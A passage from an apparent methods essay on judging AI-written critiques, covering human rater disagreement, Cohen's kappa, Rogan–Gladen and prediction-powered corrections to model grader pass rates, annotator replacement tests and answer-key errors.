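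Reviewers could also reject an analysis either because it made a false claim about the singing or because they found it shallow. Separate votes on the facts and on the judgement would have distinguished errors from differences of opinion, with little extra work, since the reviewers had already listened to the song.

It is also hard to know how strict the reviewers were, because the test didn't include any deliberately bad critiques. Zhuang and colleagues could have given reviewers some critiques of the wrong songs, as they did with their scoring model. With the swapped critiques, the model's rank correlation with experts on musicality fell from 0.90 to between 0.79 and 0.83, so it had been using song-specific information in the critiques. Checking whether experts noticed the swap would have tested the critiques more directly.

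Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same five definitions and wrote coherent critiques, but its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.57 with the experts' average ratings. MuseCritic, which had trained on 2,199 songs with such ratings, reached 0.88. Training should not have helped this much if Gemini's poor result came only from unpredictable taste, so Gemini probably didn't know what these experts valued. However, a version of MuseCritic that scored songs without writing a critique also reached 0.88, so the correlation isn't evidence that the critiques are sound.

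Taste may matter more when people choose between two songs. MuseCritic picked the song people preferred in 71.35% of 733 pairs from another dataset, and three rival models scored within four pairs of it. Differences in taste may make it hard to do much better, but models with the same weaknesses would also get similar results.

### Keeping the disagreement

Averaging experts' ratings can produce an opinion that none of them holds. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training critiques for MuseCritic from each song's average expert ratings. It had to find musical evidence that fitted those ratings, without reassessing them. Suppose two experts give a song 5 and two give it 1. The average is 3, which the prompt defines as adequate but unremarkable. Gemini would have to explain why the song is unremarkable, although two experts thought it was excellent and two thought it was terrible. Two experts checked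 each training critique against the song, but the critique still had to fit the average ratings.

Researchers remove disagreement in other ways too. In the AesCanvas check of reasons, the two people discussed their differences until they agreed. The checklists for rationale consistency leave out points on which human evaluators contradicted each other. Removing disagreement makes sense if someone has made a mistake, but if the evaluators have different tastes, it discards useful information about the work.

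Zhuang and colleagues kept some of this information by publishing the split between 82, 14 and 4 as well as the 96%. A grader could go further and predict what share of people would accept a critique, with a penalty of

(predicted share − actual share)².

If two of three people accept a critique, a grader that predicted everyone would accept it gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that predicted two thirds gets 0. Majority voting would count both as correct.

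Three reviewers are too few to measure reliably how divided experts are about a critique. If experts were evenly divided, three of them would all vote the same way a quarter of the time, while ten would do so only about once in 500. Adding reviewers only when the first three disagree would save money but miss the cases where they agreed by chance.

Even with few reviewers, researchers can report a model grader's results separately for critiques on which people agreed and critiques on which they were divided, as Elangovan and colleagues did with summaries. If the grader often differs from people where they agreed, it is probably making mistakes or lacks their expertise. If it differs only where they were divided, its grades may just reflect the minority's taste.

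## Measuring and correcting the grader's own errors

Researchers can measure a model grader's errors by having people grade some of the same critiques. If the model accepts many critiques that people reject, its pass rates may be too high, and a formula can correct them. The formula counts the human grades as correct, so it works best on questions where people mostly agree, such as whether a critique found a known bug. The experiments below tested graders of answers and other material, but the arithmetic is the same for critiques.

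### Agreement and kappa

The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of critiques that get the same grade from the model and a person. This share can be high by chance alone. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of critiques at random. They both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

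If those two graders agreed on 88% of critiques, kappa would be 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. If they each passed half the critiques, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

Neither measure shows whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. The two graders below judged the same 200 critiques, half of which people had rated good.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
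|---|---|---|
| Good critiques passed | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Bad critiques passed | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate (should be 50%) | 60% | 40% |

High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grader can rank critics. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader with an agreement rate of r can misstate a pass rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 80% agreement, one critic's score could be 20 points too high and another's 20 points too low, so only a true gap of more than 40 points would guarantee the right order. In one test, they scored ten leading models on multiple-choice questions, using Llama-3-70B's answers as the key. Llama's answers were right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

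### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good critiques that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad critiques that it rejects. For the lenient grader these are 0.9 and 0.7. If θ is the true share of good critiques, then

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

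Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose the lenient grader passes 70% of one critic's critiques and 64% of another's. The corrected rates are (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 66.7% and (0.64 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 56.7%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 10. This happens because the grader would pass 30% of the critiques from a critic that was always bad and 90% from one that was always good, so its raw pass rates span only 60 points while the true rates span 100. The raw rate is also too high for critics whose true rate is below 75% and too low for those above.

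The denominator, 0.6 here, is called Youden's J. It equals twice the grader's balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

### The price of not knowing the error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected rate less certain. Let p be the observed rate from n critiques, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ good critiques, and c the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

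[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

The table applies this to the critic with the 70% pass rate, assuming the model graded 1,000 critiques and people graded 200, half of them good. The last row is for people grading 200 random critiques without a model.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 66.7% | ±4.7 |
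| Corrected, with error rates from 200 human grades | 66.7% | ±9.5 |
| People only | 66.7% | ±6.5 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true rate. The 200 human grades are more useful alone than when used to correct the model's 1,000 grades.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better than people alone. If half the critiques are good and the model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even with unlimited model grades. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

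In the Chatbot Arena test with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human grades bring the width below 10 points. The observed pass rate in that example is 30%, which is what the lenient grader would give a critic with no good critiques. The interval is short partly because it can't go below zero. At an observed pass rate of 70%, their formula requires roughly 550 human grades.

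The correction is useful mainly because researchers can measure the grader's error rates once and apply them to new batches of critiques, even if the share of good critiques differs.

### When the grader errs differently on different critics

Reusing the grader's error rates works only if they are the same for every critic. Suppose the critic with the 70% pass rate writes long, confident critiques that often fool the grader, while the grader rejects 90% of the other critic's bad critiques. Correcting the other critic's 64% pass rate then gives (0.64 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 67.5%, and the 10-point gap disappears.

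Using the same error rates to correct every critic's score can't fix a wrong ranking either, because the formula applies the same linear function to each score. If the grader has put two critics in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap between their scores.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The grader's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B.

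| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

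Comparing J between the two models would have revealed the problem here, since the difference was far from zero, but this check can miss the problem in other cases. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

### Combining a few human grades with many model grades

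Prediction-powered inference skips the two error rates and estimates the grader's average error directly:

estimate = model's average on the large set + (people's average − model's average) on the human-graded sample.

Suppose a grading model passes 70% of a critic's 5,000 critiques. On another 200, which people also graded, the model passes 68% and people pass 62%. The model's pass rate on the sample is 6 points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 70% gives an estimate of 64% for the critic. The same subtraction works for marks from 1 to 10, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would need a separate error rate for every combination of human mark and model mark.

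A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's grades an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average on the large set − model's average on the sample).

The estimate is 64% with λ = 1, as before, and 62% with λ = 0, which uses only the human grades. The weight matters because a poor grader can widen the interval. For example, if half the critiques are good and the model disagrees with people on 30% of them, erring equally often in both directions, λ = 1 gives a wider interval than the human grades alone. A well-chosen λ avoids this when the samples are large. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* proposes a method that is guaranteed to be at least as efficient as using only real data.

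The possible saving depends on the correlation r between the model's grades and people's. With the best λ and a very large number of model grades, n human grades are worth

n / (1 − r²).

For the lenient grader, when half the critiques are good, the correlation between its grades and human grades is 0.61, so using its grades alongside 200 human grades gives an estimate as precise as 320 human grades alone would. Matching the precision of 400 human grades would require a correlation of 0.71.

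Measured savings are about this size. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4's preferences to help estimate how often GPT-3.5-turbo beat other chatbots. They report that this increased the effective number of human votes by up to 50%, so 1,000 votes could be as informative as 1,500.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, bigger savings were rare and appeared only when a leading model graded much weaker ones. This is a problem for anyone testing a new critic that may be better than the available graders.

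Newer models still can't fully replace human graders. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels matched only 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot answers. The paper describes classifiers that predict where GPT-5.2's labels will match human ones, so that researchers can use them selectively.

Prediction-powered inference also needs a human-graded sample that resembles the rest of the critiques. If researchers fill the sample with equal numbers of good and bad critiques, the lenient grader will pass 60% of it and people will pass 50%. Subtracting that 10-point difference from an observed pass rate of 70% gives 60%, but the true rate is 66.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate here because it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad critiques. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results didn't influence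 which items people graded. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they did.

On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. It estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, which misses the true lead of 4.8. The method is unbiased when the sample is random, so this sample was probably unrepresentative by chance. For comparing critics, PPI++ with a random sample of human grades for each critic is still the safest of these options. Using the same grader error rates for every critic makes sense only after someone has checked that the rates are the same.

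### Can a model replace a human grader?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can take a person's place. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

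Suppose three people rate a critique 4, 4 and 2, and the model rates it 4. If the person who gave the 2 is left out, the model matches both remaining ratings and that person matches neither, so the model wins. If one of the people who gave a 4 is left out, the model and that person each match one of the two remaining ratings, and the tie counts as a win for both.

The model beats a person if its share of wins and ties across all items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half the people. When the people are experts, the allowance is a generous 20 percentage points. A model that did at least as well as an expert on 70% of items could pass even if the expert did at least as well as the model on 85%.

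Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success depended on the question. For a set of skin lesion images, all the models they tested passed on colour but struggled with shape.

Their test needs the same people to grade many items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human grades each, replaces one grade per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement. The model passes if its grades increase disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human grades have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement (1 − alpha) is 0.40, so alpha with the model's grades has to stay above 0.56.

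Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 71 passed (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt, though some of that increase may come from having several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65 on ratings of summaries but cut it from 0.31 to 0.06 on a dataset about persuasion, so passing on one task is little evidence that a model will pass on another.

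About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgement to preserve. In their simulations, a random grader sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1.

None of these datasets consists of critiques, but CriticEval's three human ratings per critique would be enough for the newer test. A grader that passes can agree well with human raters overall and still favour one critic.

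### Errors in the answer key

Objective scores have a similar problem because stored labels contain errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them. Leading models still failed some school-level word problems on the cleaned versions. Errors in the original labels had obscured these failures.

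Errors in the answer key matter most for the best critics. Suppose 5% of the key's verdicts are wrong, and a critic is right 99% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the key's. The critic's measured accuracy will be 94.1%, and about five in six of its apparent errors will be errors in the key.

A key based only on final answers can be much worse. Among ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions with the right final answer, 51.8% contain a wrong step, so a critic that judged the reasoning perfectly would agree with such a key only 48.2% of the time.

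Mistakes in human grades also distort the corrections above. If people mislabel 5% of critiques in a sample that is half good, the lenient grader's sensitivity will appear to be 0.87 and its specificity 0.67. J falls from 0.60 to 0.54, so the formula converts the 6-point gap between the two critics to 11 points instead of 10.

### What a report should state

A grader's measured error rate applies only to the version and prompt that were tested. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed, changed the grader, and found that upgrades didn't reliably help. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a robust gain over the previous size, and none of the steps between MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 did. Running one grader several times and combining its grades adds little if it keeps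 making the same mistakes. When the grader changes, researchers can measure the new one's error rate on the old human-graded sample without paying for more labels.

For the critic with the 70% pass rate, a full report might include these details.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-5.5, with the exact version and settings, one run per critique |
| Prompt | The full text, including the rule for passing a critique |
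| Reference | A description of the known bug, and who wrote it |
| Human sample | 200 of this critic's critiques, 100 good and 100 bad, graded by people who couldn't see the model's grades |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.94) |
| Specificity | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78) |
| Raw pass rate | 70% of 1,000 critiques (67% to 73%) |
| Corrected pass rate | 67% (57% to 76%), by the Rogan–Gladen formula |

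A comparison of two critics also needs the grader's error rates for each critic separately, and the difference in J with its interval. If J is low, or clearly differs between the critics, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking whichever estimate looks best.
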